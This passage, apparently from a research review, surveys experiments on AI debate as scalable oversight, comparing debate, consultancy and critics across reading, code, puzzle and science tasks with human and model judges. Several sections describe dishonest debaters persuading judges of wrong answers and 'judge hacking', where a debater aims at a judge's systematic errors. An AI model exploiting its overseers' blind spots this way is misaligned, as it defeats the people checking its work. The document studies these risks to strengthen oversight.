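| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 21 people | 3 | 60% (no help), 78% (consultancy) | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | 48% (no help), 54% (consultancy) | 76% |

Better drafts only partly explain why Khan and colleagues succeeded where the 2023 study had failed. In an early trial, they used a similar version of GPT-4 without selecting among drafts, and human judges still did better with debate than with consultancy. Different prompts and questions may explain the rest of the difference.

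The 60% baseline for people without help comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so the gain of 28 points is approximate. The model judge's 54% with a consultant is also a weak baseline. In a talk about these studies, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael points out that the judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge who always agrees with a consultant scores exactly 50%, so the 54% mostly reflects the judge's tendency to agree.

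The basic result has held up on other texts. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used different models and added two more sets of questions about articles hidden from the judge. Debate again beat both consultancy and answering without the article, except with the weakest of four judges, which did no better with debate than without help. Researchers still use the design, for instance in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025). The accuracy figures are old, though, because GPT-4-Turbo is several generations behind current models, both as a debater and as a judge.

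### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

A persuasive enough model could convince the judge of a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues tested this by measuring how persuasive each debater was and how accurate the judge became.

They measured persuasiveness by how often the judge picked a debater's answer. Since some answers are easier to defend than others, each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping sides. This measure does not require anyone to know the correct answer. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four models, varying how many drafts each could choose from and whether it revised them after criticism. They entered these in a tournament and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability

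1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

The GPT-4-Turbo debater from the main experiment had a rating of 141, and a GPT-3.5-Turbo debater that also chose from 16 drafts had a rating of −60. The rating formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win about 76% of their debates.

Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions. The judge found the correct answer more often when the debater had a higher rating. More persuasive debaters were better at arguing for either answer, but especially the correct one, so when two equally persuasive copies met, the one defending the correct answer had an advantage. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, because nobody was there to answer the dishonest ones.

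People's verdicts were also less accurate when weaker models debated, although on different questions. Their accuracy was nearly the same with either of the two weaker debaters in that test, even though the debaters' ratings were 139 points apart, so ratings from model judges are only a rough guide to what persuades people.

The trend for judges to be more accurate when debaters are more persuasive is encouraging for anyone who wants to train models to win debates, but it is not firmly established. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller effect, and in their experiments, letting a debater choose the best of four drafts made it more persuasive without making the judge measurably more accurate. Training for honesty may also have made all these models worse at defending wrong answers. A model that lied more skilfully could weaken or reverse the trend.

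### What extra rounds added

Extra rounds hardly helped on QuALITY, unlike in the halving game, where every round brings the judge closer to the error. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds and found that model judges did best after one or two. With more rounds, GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate, while GPT-3.5-Turbo got markedly worse. Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one without a significant effect. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reports equal accuracy after one turn and after two.

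Khan and colleagues found that more rounds did not help. They suspect this is because the honest debater often failed to find new evidence, which gave the dishonest debater more chances to persuade the judge. These debates also do not narrow to a single point as the halving game does. The judge reads the whole transcript, and one good quotation in the opening statement may already settle the question. Khan and colleagues still used three rounds so that debaters could criticise each other in the second and defend themselves in the third.

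In debates, questions from the judge did not affect the accuracy of human judges and made model judges less accurate. But in consultancy, model judges did better with more rounds, perhaps because asking questions made them less inclined to believe the consultant.

Human judges may still need a second round. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the mistaken debate verdicts they examined, the judge had ended the debate after the first round, before either side could answer the other. They did not compare fixed numbers of rounds, so their results can't show how much a second round would have helped.

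### Is it the arguing or the quotations?

Without the software that checks quotations against the text, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is true. The judge in these debates can therefore fully trust only the verified quotations.

Debate may work on QuALITY mainly as a way of searching a text. The judge can't see the story, so two models pick out the relevant passages for the judge to read. If so, the results provide little evidence about whether debate helps judges follow reasoning that is too hard for them, as its inventors hoped it would.

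A good deal of evidence supports this reading. In the single-turn study, quotations raised accuracy and arguments did not. Khan and colleagues tested the two separately with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. It did worst when debaters could argue but not quote, better when they could do both, and best when they could only quote. Any argument seemed to help the dishonest side. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey during the early trials, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong in the main experiment, the correct debater had chosen its quotations badly.

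Verified quotations may also explain part of the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. Within each family of models, the stronger debaters used more of them, while the weaker ones were more likely to make quotations up. A debater that finds better passages will win more often and also give the judge more information about the story.

Kenton and colleagues found that judges, even weak models, did better when given the article than with any debate. A story of 7,000 tokens is a small input for a current model, which can answer questions about it without a debate. Debate could be useful when the material is far too long for the judge to read, or when the judge is a person with little time.

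Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, even though consultancy showed them more of the story. The consultant quoted more new text per round than the two debaters together (402 characters against 362) and revealed more of the story overall (5.8% against 3.5%), so seeing more text can't alone explain debate's advantage. Michael and colleagues think an opponent makes claims more believable even without a quotation, because the opponent would probably have replied to a false one. The missing bounty hunters are an example of this.

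Their figures also fit another explanation, that who chooses what the judge reads matters more than how much the judge reads. A dishonest consultant can quote at length and still leave out the passage that would expose the lie, whereas an opponent will look for it. In the bridge report example, A had cut the start of a sentence, and B won by supplying it. This is still retrieval, but the judge could not have relied on A to do it.

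Khan and colleagues accept that their results apply only where debaters can offer verified evidence, and they expect useful debates in other fields to need such evidence too. A debate about physics might draw on experimental data, and one about mathematics might need access to a simulator. Although results were better with quotations alone, Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in the transcript because people find it more natural to read with both.

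The value of an opponent also depends on how often the first model is wrong. Kenton and colleagues had a model argue for the answer it believed. On questions about an article hidden from the judges, the model chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate when nobody opposed it. But when it chose wrongly, judges were much better at noticing the error if it had an opponent. Those cases matter most for supervision, so a small loss of accuracy elsewhere may be acceptable.

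The most direct test of the objection would be to compare debate with a neutral search tool that shows the judge an equal amount of text, but none of these studies did this. Another test is to show the judge all the evidence, so that retrieval gives no advantage. Khan and colleagues tried this before they settled on QuALITY, and in most of those trials debate did not help.

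## Does debate help when the judge sees everything the debaters see?

Debate can help when the judge sees everything, but the gains are smaller and less reliable than when the text is hidden from the judge. In a large 2024 study, weak judges who read a debate did little or no better than judges who answered the question without one. Experiments in 2026 with stronger models showed clear gains on some programming problems and logic puzzles. A single comment from a critic produced these gains, and later rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

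### A gap in ability

People who supervise a capable AI system can often read everything it has read, but they may still lack the skill or time to find its mistakes. For example, a programmer reviewing a model's code can see every line, and a mathematician checking its proof can see every step. Kenton and colleagues expect future systems to surpass people in mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge. They argued in 2024 that experiments should reproduce such gaps in ability, not only the artificial gap in information that researchers create by hiding a story from the judge.

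Debate also has to improve on a stronger starting point here, because a judge who can see the whole problem can try to solve it alone. Almost any help raises the score of a judge who has to guess because it can't see the story. When the judge sees everything, debate may even do harm, since a debater can talk the judge out of a correct answer. Carro and colleagues therefore record what judges believe before the debate starts. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a correct verdict came from the arguments or from what the judge already knew.

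When the judge can read the whole proof or program, a debater can only give reasons to look at one line rather than another.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues (2024) took 128 questions from each of nine sets and reduced the answer choices to two, one correct and one wrong. Three of the sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. In five others, the judge saw everything the debaters saw: mathematics problems, artificial logic puzzles, graduate-level science, college-level questions on many subjects, and TruthfulQA, which is designed to catch models that repeat common falsehoods. The ninth set combined text with images, which the judge could also see.

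Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides over three rounds, picking the most persuasive of four drafts each time. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate made judges more accurate than consultancy did on every kind of task, which earlier work had shown only for QuALITY. On the five text sets with nothing hidden, the comparison with direct answering came out differently for each judge:

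| Judge | Strength relative to the debaters | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Much weaker | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | Weaker | More accurate (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Weaker | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | The same model | Less accurate |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images, and there the difference was not significant either.

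Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. Neither explanation applies to the two judges of intermediate strength, which gained little or nothing. Even the gain for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence that debate helps. If debate made no difference, a gap that large would still appear about one time in 27, and making the comparison with four judges raised the chance of seeing one.

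Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judges were not used to the task, because developers train and test models mainly on answering questions and rarely on deciding who won an argument. Extra training on judging debates might help, though they did not test this. Showing the judge six worked examples made no significant difference, and asking it to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. The researchers suspect that the weaker judges' own reasoning led them to disregard better reasoning from the debaters.

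Debaters found it easier to argue for the correct answer than for the wrong one, especially when nothing was hidden from the judge, which supports the theory. More persuasive debaters had made the judge more accurate on the reading tests, but they did not clearly do so on these tasks. A judge that can see the whole problem probably depends less on the debaters.

### Letting the consultant choose its answer

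Debate's lead over consultancy is less impressive than it looks, because a consultant who is assigned an answer argues for the wrong one half the time. A judge who believes whatever the consultant says therefore scores only 50%. If the consultant may argue for the answer it believes, the same judge, though no more discerning, scores 84% on the five text sets with nothing hidden, because Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the correct answer to 84% of those questions.

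Kenton and colleagues describe the harsher version as simulating the worst case of training on human feedback, in which the people giving the feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. But a developer deciding whether to use debate would want to know how it compares with a single model that gives its honest best answer. Open consultancy, which Fabien Roger proposed in 2024, makes that comparison possible. Kenton and colleagues reused the consultancies they had already run, keeping only those in which the assigned answer was the one the model would have given anyway. They selected the "open debates" in the same way.

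On this fairer test, with nothing hidden, debate lost its lead in overall accuracy. The strongest judge was about equally accurate after open debate and open consultancy, and the weaker judges were less accurate after debate. But the two methods led to different mistakes. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to side with the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they rejected far more of the wrong answers but also some of the right ones.

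Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 84 right. A judge who accepts everything gives 84 correct verdicts and rewards all 16 errors. A second judge rejects ten of the errors and ten of the right answers. This judge also gives 84 correct verdicts but rewards only six errors. The second judge is usually better for training, because a model rewarded for its errors learns to repeat them.

In open consultancy, judges were more easily fooled when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer itself than when researchers had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are also harder than average for the judge. If so, experiments that assign sides make supervision look easier than it is.

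### As the gap widens

Supervisors will need debate most when the debaters are far more capable than the judge, so it matters how the judge's accuracy changes as that gap grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had 13 models debate and judge one another. They gave each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater, and compared both with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They used 20 questions from each of four sets that Kenton and colleagues also used. In two of these sets, TruthfulQA and the logic puzzles, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

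On both sets, models with stronger general abilities were better judges, but they were not better at persuading a judge when they debated. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a good judge could resist very persuasive models. But the result also falls short of the hope behind the theory, that stronger debaters would make the judge's task easier. Stronger models may also judge better partly because they are more likely to know the answer already, regardless of the debate.

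Engels and colleagues then extended these trends to a gap of 400 points, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. They estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for choosing between two answers at random. That estimate assumes developers bridge the gap in the best possible number of steps, with each checked model supervising a slightly stronger one. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the models they tested were at most 274 points apart and each set had only 20 questions. Still, it gives no reason to expect that debate alone would bridge a large gap.

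### A critic for code and puzzles

The judges in these studies chose between two ready-made answers. In training, a judge more often has to decide whether a single answer is good enough to reward. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested debate on this kind of decision. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic worked through it and then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct.

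They used 976 problems from programming competitions, where hidden tests show whether a program works, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid without error. The gap in ability between debater and judge was sometimes large. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 63% of the puzzles on its own, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 13%.

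Elasky and colleagues compared four setups. The judge saw the proposer's answer alone, the answer with the proposer's speeches defending it (a form of open consultancy), the answer with one comment from the critic, or a full debate with rebuttals from both sides.

They scored the judges with a measure called macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge who accepts everything. The calculation starts with the correct answers. Precision, *P*, is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall, *R*, is the share of correct answers that the judge accepted. The F1 score combines them:

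F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The same calculation for the wrong answers gives a second score, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 60% of the proposer's answers are correct and the judge accepts every answer, the judge's accuracy is 60%. Its F1 score is 0.75 for the correct answers but 0 for the wrong ones, because it never identified any. Its macro-F1 is therefore 0.375.

By this measure, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debaters and judge, and made no significant difference in the other two. One of the gains depended partly on the wording of the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pairing gained 7 points on code instead of 14, because the judge did better with consultancy. In June 2026 the researchers rewrote *When does debate help a weak judge?* and added three pairings on olympiad-style mathematics. The table gives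 macro-F1 as a percentage for all eight:

| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
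| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Debate had a significant advantage over consultancy in five of the eight pairings. Showing the judge the answer alone is closer to what a developer would otherwise do, and debate beat that by about five points or more in only four pairings. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did 6 points better with debate than with consultancy, but no better than with the answer alone. In that case the proposer's speeches had misled the judge, and adding a critic only offset that effect.

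The mathematics results also warrant more caution than the rest. In May, Elasky and colleagues had left mathematics out of their main results because models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps, even on new olympiad problems. A critic could then be right to attack the reasoning behind an answer that was scored as correct.

### When the critic helped

Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree, a branching structure of *n* connected points, in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number *s*. The proposer's program rejected *s* as impossible only if it was less than *n*. It should have rejected any *s* below 2*n* − 1, the smallest possible sum, which occurs when every other point is connected directly to the root. The root's subtree then has size *n*, and the other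 *n* − 1 subtrees each have size 1.

Without a critic, the judge went through the sample inputs supplied with the problem, found that the program handled them correctly, and accepted it. The critic pointed out the true minimum sum and gave a case that broke the program. For *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, the program would try to build a tree, although the sum can't be less than 5. The judge only had to confirm this objection, not solve the problem. It worked out the minimum for itself, traced a small case of this kind and changed its verdict.

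A similar objection failed with the gpt-oss models. The critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong result for *n* = 0. The judge drew up a table of checks, wrongly wrote in it that the program treated zero as a special case, and confidently rejected the objection.

From cases like these, Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps under two conditions. First, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. This was true of the three pairings that gained in May. In the other two, the critic was no better than a judge who saw only the answer, so it had little to contribute. All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at writing them, including the two whose debates did not help, so that advantage alone wasn't enough.

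The second condition is that the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues counted how often the judge did some checking of its own in transcripts that ended in a correct verdict. In the three successful pairings, it did so in more than 90% of the debates. The gpt-oss judge did so 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% of the time in debate, where the critic's presence may have taken the place of its own checking.

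The evidence for the second condition is weaker than it looks, because these figures cover only correct verdicts. In the June version, the judge's recall for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 88% when the critic was right to 47% when it was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, since the questions a critic gets wrong tend to be harder. But the researchers now think much of the benefit comes from the critic's greater ability, and that the judge is probably often just approving what the critic says.

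A further test with the larger Qwen pairing supports the same conclusion. Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge with a copy of the stronger model used for debating. The judge's score with consultancy rose from 69 to about 81, while its score with debate barely changed from 83. Debate's advantage shrank to about 3 points because the judge could do most of the critic's work itself.

### What the later rounds added

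Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. Extra rounds hardly helped in earlier studies either. A later section gives the savings from stopping after the first critique.

Unlike the halving game, these debates had no rules that forced the debaters to narrow their dispute to a single step. If the critic's first comment names the faulty line, they have nothing left to narrow down. No rule requires them to find the line later if that comment misses it. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the limits of this looser format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Elasky and colleagues add that rebuttals might still be useful in training, where debaters could learn to use them better.

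They also caution that their explanation accounts for only the five pairings they tested in May, which is too few to establish a general rule. They recommend testing debate on a new kind of task before relying on it. A developer would take a small set of answers already known to be right or wrong, measure whether the critic beats the judge on them, and read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks anything.

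### Is a critic that may agree an opponent?

In a comment on the post, a researcher who had worked on adversarial debate objected that this method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a model with some extra steps to help it mark answers. The theory of debate relies on an opponent that gains by exposing a lie, but the critic in this method had no stake in the outcome and was free to agree. Its comments were useful because it was capable and apparently honest, and a supervisor can't assume that a system it is checking is honest. If such a critic endorsed a false answer, the judge might trust the answer more than it would without a critic.

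The reply to *When does debate help a weak judge?* accepts that the format is collaborative, and explains that it was chosen as the fairest match for open consultancy, in which the proposer also argues only for what it believes. For future training, the reply proposes opposing rewards when proposer and critic disagree, no reward when they agree, and a penalty for both when they agree on a wrong answer. The penalty would discourage careless agreement, but someone has to notice that the shared answer is wrong. Debate is meant for problems where nobody has a list of correct answers, so the weak judge would have to notice the error.

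Another reader pointed out that the critic and the judge always came from the same family of models. They may therefore communicate unusually well, or miss the same errors. The authors thought the second effect was more likely and planned to test critics and judges from different families.

The first commenter also worried that macro-F1 favours debate. A judge who guesses at random gets a higher macro-F1 by accepting half the answers than by accepting nearly all of them, and consultancy makes judges more inclined to accept. The authors conceded that their paper had not dealt with this and ran further checks. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, the difference in how often judges accepted answers could explain only about 1 of the 14 points. Plain accuracy also improved significantly in all five successful pairings, though the gains were smaller, at about 11 points on the puzzles, 8 on code,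 and 2.5 and 5 on mathematics.

### Experts who may change their minds

If a critic is useful even when it can agree, debaters may not need to oppose each other. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, presented in July 2026, tests this on very difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level. The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. They kept the 620 cases in which the paired models disagreed and one was right. The judges were two much smaller models, which got about 20% of these questions right on their own.

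In the debates, each expert had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the collaborative version, the experts looked for the crux, the premise or step on which they differed, and after each exchange each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The researchers also tried double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case from each expert and the experts never interact.

The judges were right 62.1% of the time after the collaboration, 57.0% after double consultancy, where they read two independent opinions, and 49.2% after a debate. Since one of the experts' two answers was always correct, choosing between them at random would have been right 50% of the time. This is a poor result for debate, which is supposed to help with this kind of gap between judges and experts.

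It is less clear that the collaboration worked as supervision. Always following the stronger expert in each pair, without discussion, would have scored 64.6%. The discussions between GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking did slightly better than Kimi alone (67.6% against 64.9%), but those between GPT-4o and Claude did clearly worse than Claude alone (56.5% against 64.4%). Collaboration also beat debate only when the judge was weak, and with the two stronger tiers of judge, debate scored about 3 to 4 points higher.

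The judge rarely had to choose between competing answers, because the experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. The judge then accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. This makes the method closer to multi-agent debate than to a check on models that the judge has reason to distrust. The researchers assume that the experts are honest, and they warn of "agreement traps", in which both experts settle on the wrong answer. In every discussion, one of the two experts started with the right answer, but in an agreement trap neither was still defending it when the judge gave its verdict.

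## Do people and models judge debates equally well?

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that people judged debates better than models did under every method they tested. In later studies, model judges have matched people on claims about COVID-19 and scored far higher than people on questions about technology. But those models probably knew many of the answers beforehand, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they follow an argument. A more useful measure is how often a debate corrects a judge who starts out wrong, and how often it misleads one who starts out right.

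### People and models read the same debates

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments that they expected few laypeople to know well, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers. Each question pairs a true statement with a false one. In one question, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the government funded exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable.

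Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. In the debate on supersonic flight, one debater cited Concorde and the American ban of 1973. The other denied that a working supersonic airliner had existed, arguing, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

The human judges first stated a general belief about the topic, such as whether anyone has ever built a supersonic aircraft. They then chose between the two statements, read one debate and chose again. The researchers analysed data from 507 people across five versions of the experiment, 92 of them in the basic version, and balanced the groups so that about half began with a false general belief. They also collected more than 75,000 judgements from models. The table shows accuracy for people and for models that had no instructions about what to believe. Its last column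 gives the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if debate made no difference, corrected for the number of comparisons.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
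| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Consultancy did not help people. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

### How much the starting point explains

The result for people is less impressive than a gain of 16 points suggests. They chose between two answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Their score of 57.6% means that 53 of the 92 people were right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven. They also began below 50%, partly because of how the researchers had balanced the group. If the debate had just left everyone unsure and guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%, which is more than half of the gain.

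Individual changes of mind are better evidence that debate helped. After debate, 19 of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one. Only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer gave it up, whereas about half would have if they had been guessing. After consultancy, 16 of the 39 people who began with the wrong answer corrected it and 18 of the 41 who began with the right answer gave it up, so they were about equally likely to change their minds in either direction.

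Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell because it abandoned 17 of its 162 right answers and corrected only 5 of its 28 wrong ones. It abandoned right answers about as often as people did, roughly one time in ten, but it had far more of them to lose. If people had started at 85% and changed their minds at the rates above, their accuracy would also have fallen, to about 81%. People corrected a larger share of their wrong answers (35% against 18%), but 28 cases are too few to establish a difference.

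GPT-5.2 arguably gained more from debate than people did. Its error rate fell by more than a third, from 15.2% to 9.6%, while people's fell by a little over a quarter. The study's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is therefore too simple. It best fits the small model Gemma-3-4B, which debate reduced from fairly accurate to no better than guessing. That result agrees with *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which reports gains only for judges above a certain level of ability.

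Carro and colleagues also tried to give the models a more human starting point by instructing half of the judges to hold a false general belief. Accuracy before the debate was then close to 50%. Debate raised it significantly for GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%), but not for the other three commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy when given a false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. This is hard to interpret because the instructions asked the judge both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction.

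Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would explain why model judges gained so much on Khan's hidden stories and so little here. They acknowledge that they wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

In another version, people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%). Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the interval includes 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

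### Judges who have already made up their minds

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied debates about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong views. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, for instance that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued both sides for three rounds with reference sources to cite, and judges could ask questions. The study covers 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

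Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for people with mainstream views (15 points) than for sceptics (5 points). Debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The advantage differed because consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics more accurate. When mainstream judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, 60% of them gave it up.

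Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than the baseline.

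These results are more convincing than the basic experiment by Carro and colleagues, because judges ended well above 50% and there were more judgements. However, each person judged several debates, so the 448 verdicts are not independent. Part of the gain may also come from the debaters having sources that the judges lacked.

Models judged the same kind of debate about as well as people, with 69.8% accuracy. When Rahman and colleagues told the models to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, accuracy rose to 78.5%. They consider such judges promising for supervision. It is too early to rely on them, because Carro and colleagues found that models judged much worse with assigned beliefs than without them. The two studies' instructions may differ in how much they made a model set aside what it knew.

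People may also lose an advantage they had in earlier experiments. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed a study that had seemed to show that simple oversight methods worked. They conclude in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not. People will have this advantage less often as models learn more.

### Order, length, tone and resemblance

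Judges also respond to features of a debate that have nothing to do with who is right. Researchers have mostly measured this in models that compare two answers, but the same habits could affect a debate:

- **Order.** Some judges favour whichever argument they read first, or last.
- **Length.** A longer argument can seem more thorough, even if the extra words add nothing.
- **Tone.** A judge who can't check a claim may go by how confidently the debater states it. The denial that Concorde was a working airliner is an example of a confident falsehood.
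- **Resemblance.** A model may prefer text written by itself or by a similar model.

Stronger models are less biased by the order and padding of answers, but they still show both biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how often a judge changed its verdict when two answers swapped places. On a test of how well judges recognise answers that follow instructions, the small model Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict 32% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for several MiniMax models. The measured bias towards answers padded with harmless filler was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

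Researchers usually guard against order effects by judging every debate twice, with the sides swapped. Carro and colleagues did this, so their 100 questions produced 200 debates. A judge who always chose the first speaker would then be right exactly half the time, so this bias would favour neither the true answer nor the false one. Swapping doubles the amount of judging and does not make such a judge any more useful. Word limits reduce the effect of length, and using copies of one model for both debaters prevents either from resembling the judge more than the other does.

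A tendency to approve any answer is harder to remove. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, reports that most models tested as checkers almost always agreed with the answer, whether or not it was correct. Judged debate partly avoids this problem because the judge must reject one side. In formats where a critic may agree with the proposer, however, the judge can still approve everything.

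### Errors that a debater can aim for

If several judges read the same debate, or one judge answers the same question several times, random errors largely cancel out but systematic errors remain, because the judges make the same mistake each time. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that such errors could let a dishonest debater win.

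The halving game, in which Bob traced Alice's false total to a single number, shows how a judge that reads 99.9% of the numbers correctly can still rule for the wrong debater. Suppose the judge misreads only one of the 1,024 numbers, the 777th, which is 63 but which it always reads as 163. Alice puts her whole error there. Bob again makes no mistake and leads the judge to that number, which alone decides the debate. The judge looks it up, sees 163 and rules for Alice.

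Alice has to know about the weakness or find it by trial and error, and training gives a model many chances to find it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Kenton and colleagues found in their training experiments that critics learned to sway a weak judge, as the next section describes.

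The theorems about debate have the same weakness, since they allow for random disagreement between raters but not for shared mistakes. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Hilton and Irving discuss changes to debate that would partly protect it against such mistakes. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased and context-dependent judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

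Accuracy figures like those above cannot show how serious the danger is. Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a fixed statement, so they measured how often judges err on average. But a debater free to choose its claims could look for cases where the judge errs.

### Juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose juries, an old idea, as one remedy. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. But when judges are usually wrong, a jury does worse than a single judge. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of seven is right 29% of the time.

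Model judges are far from independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries made from one Qwen3 model, and about 0.7 within MiniMax juries. By a standard statistical formula, *n* votes with a correlation of ρ between their errors are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Seven votes with a correlation of 0.95 are therefore worth 1.04, so the other six judges add almost nothing.

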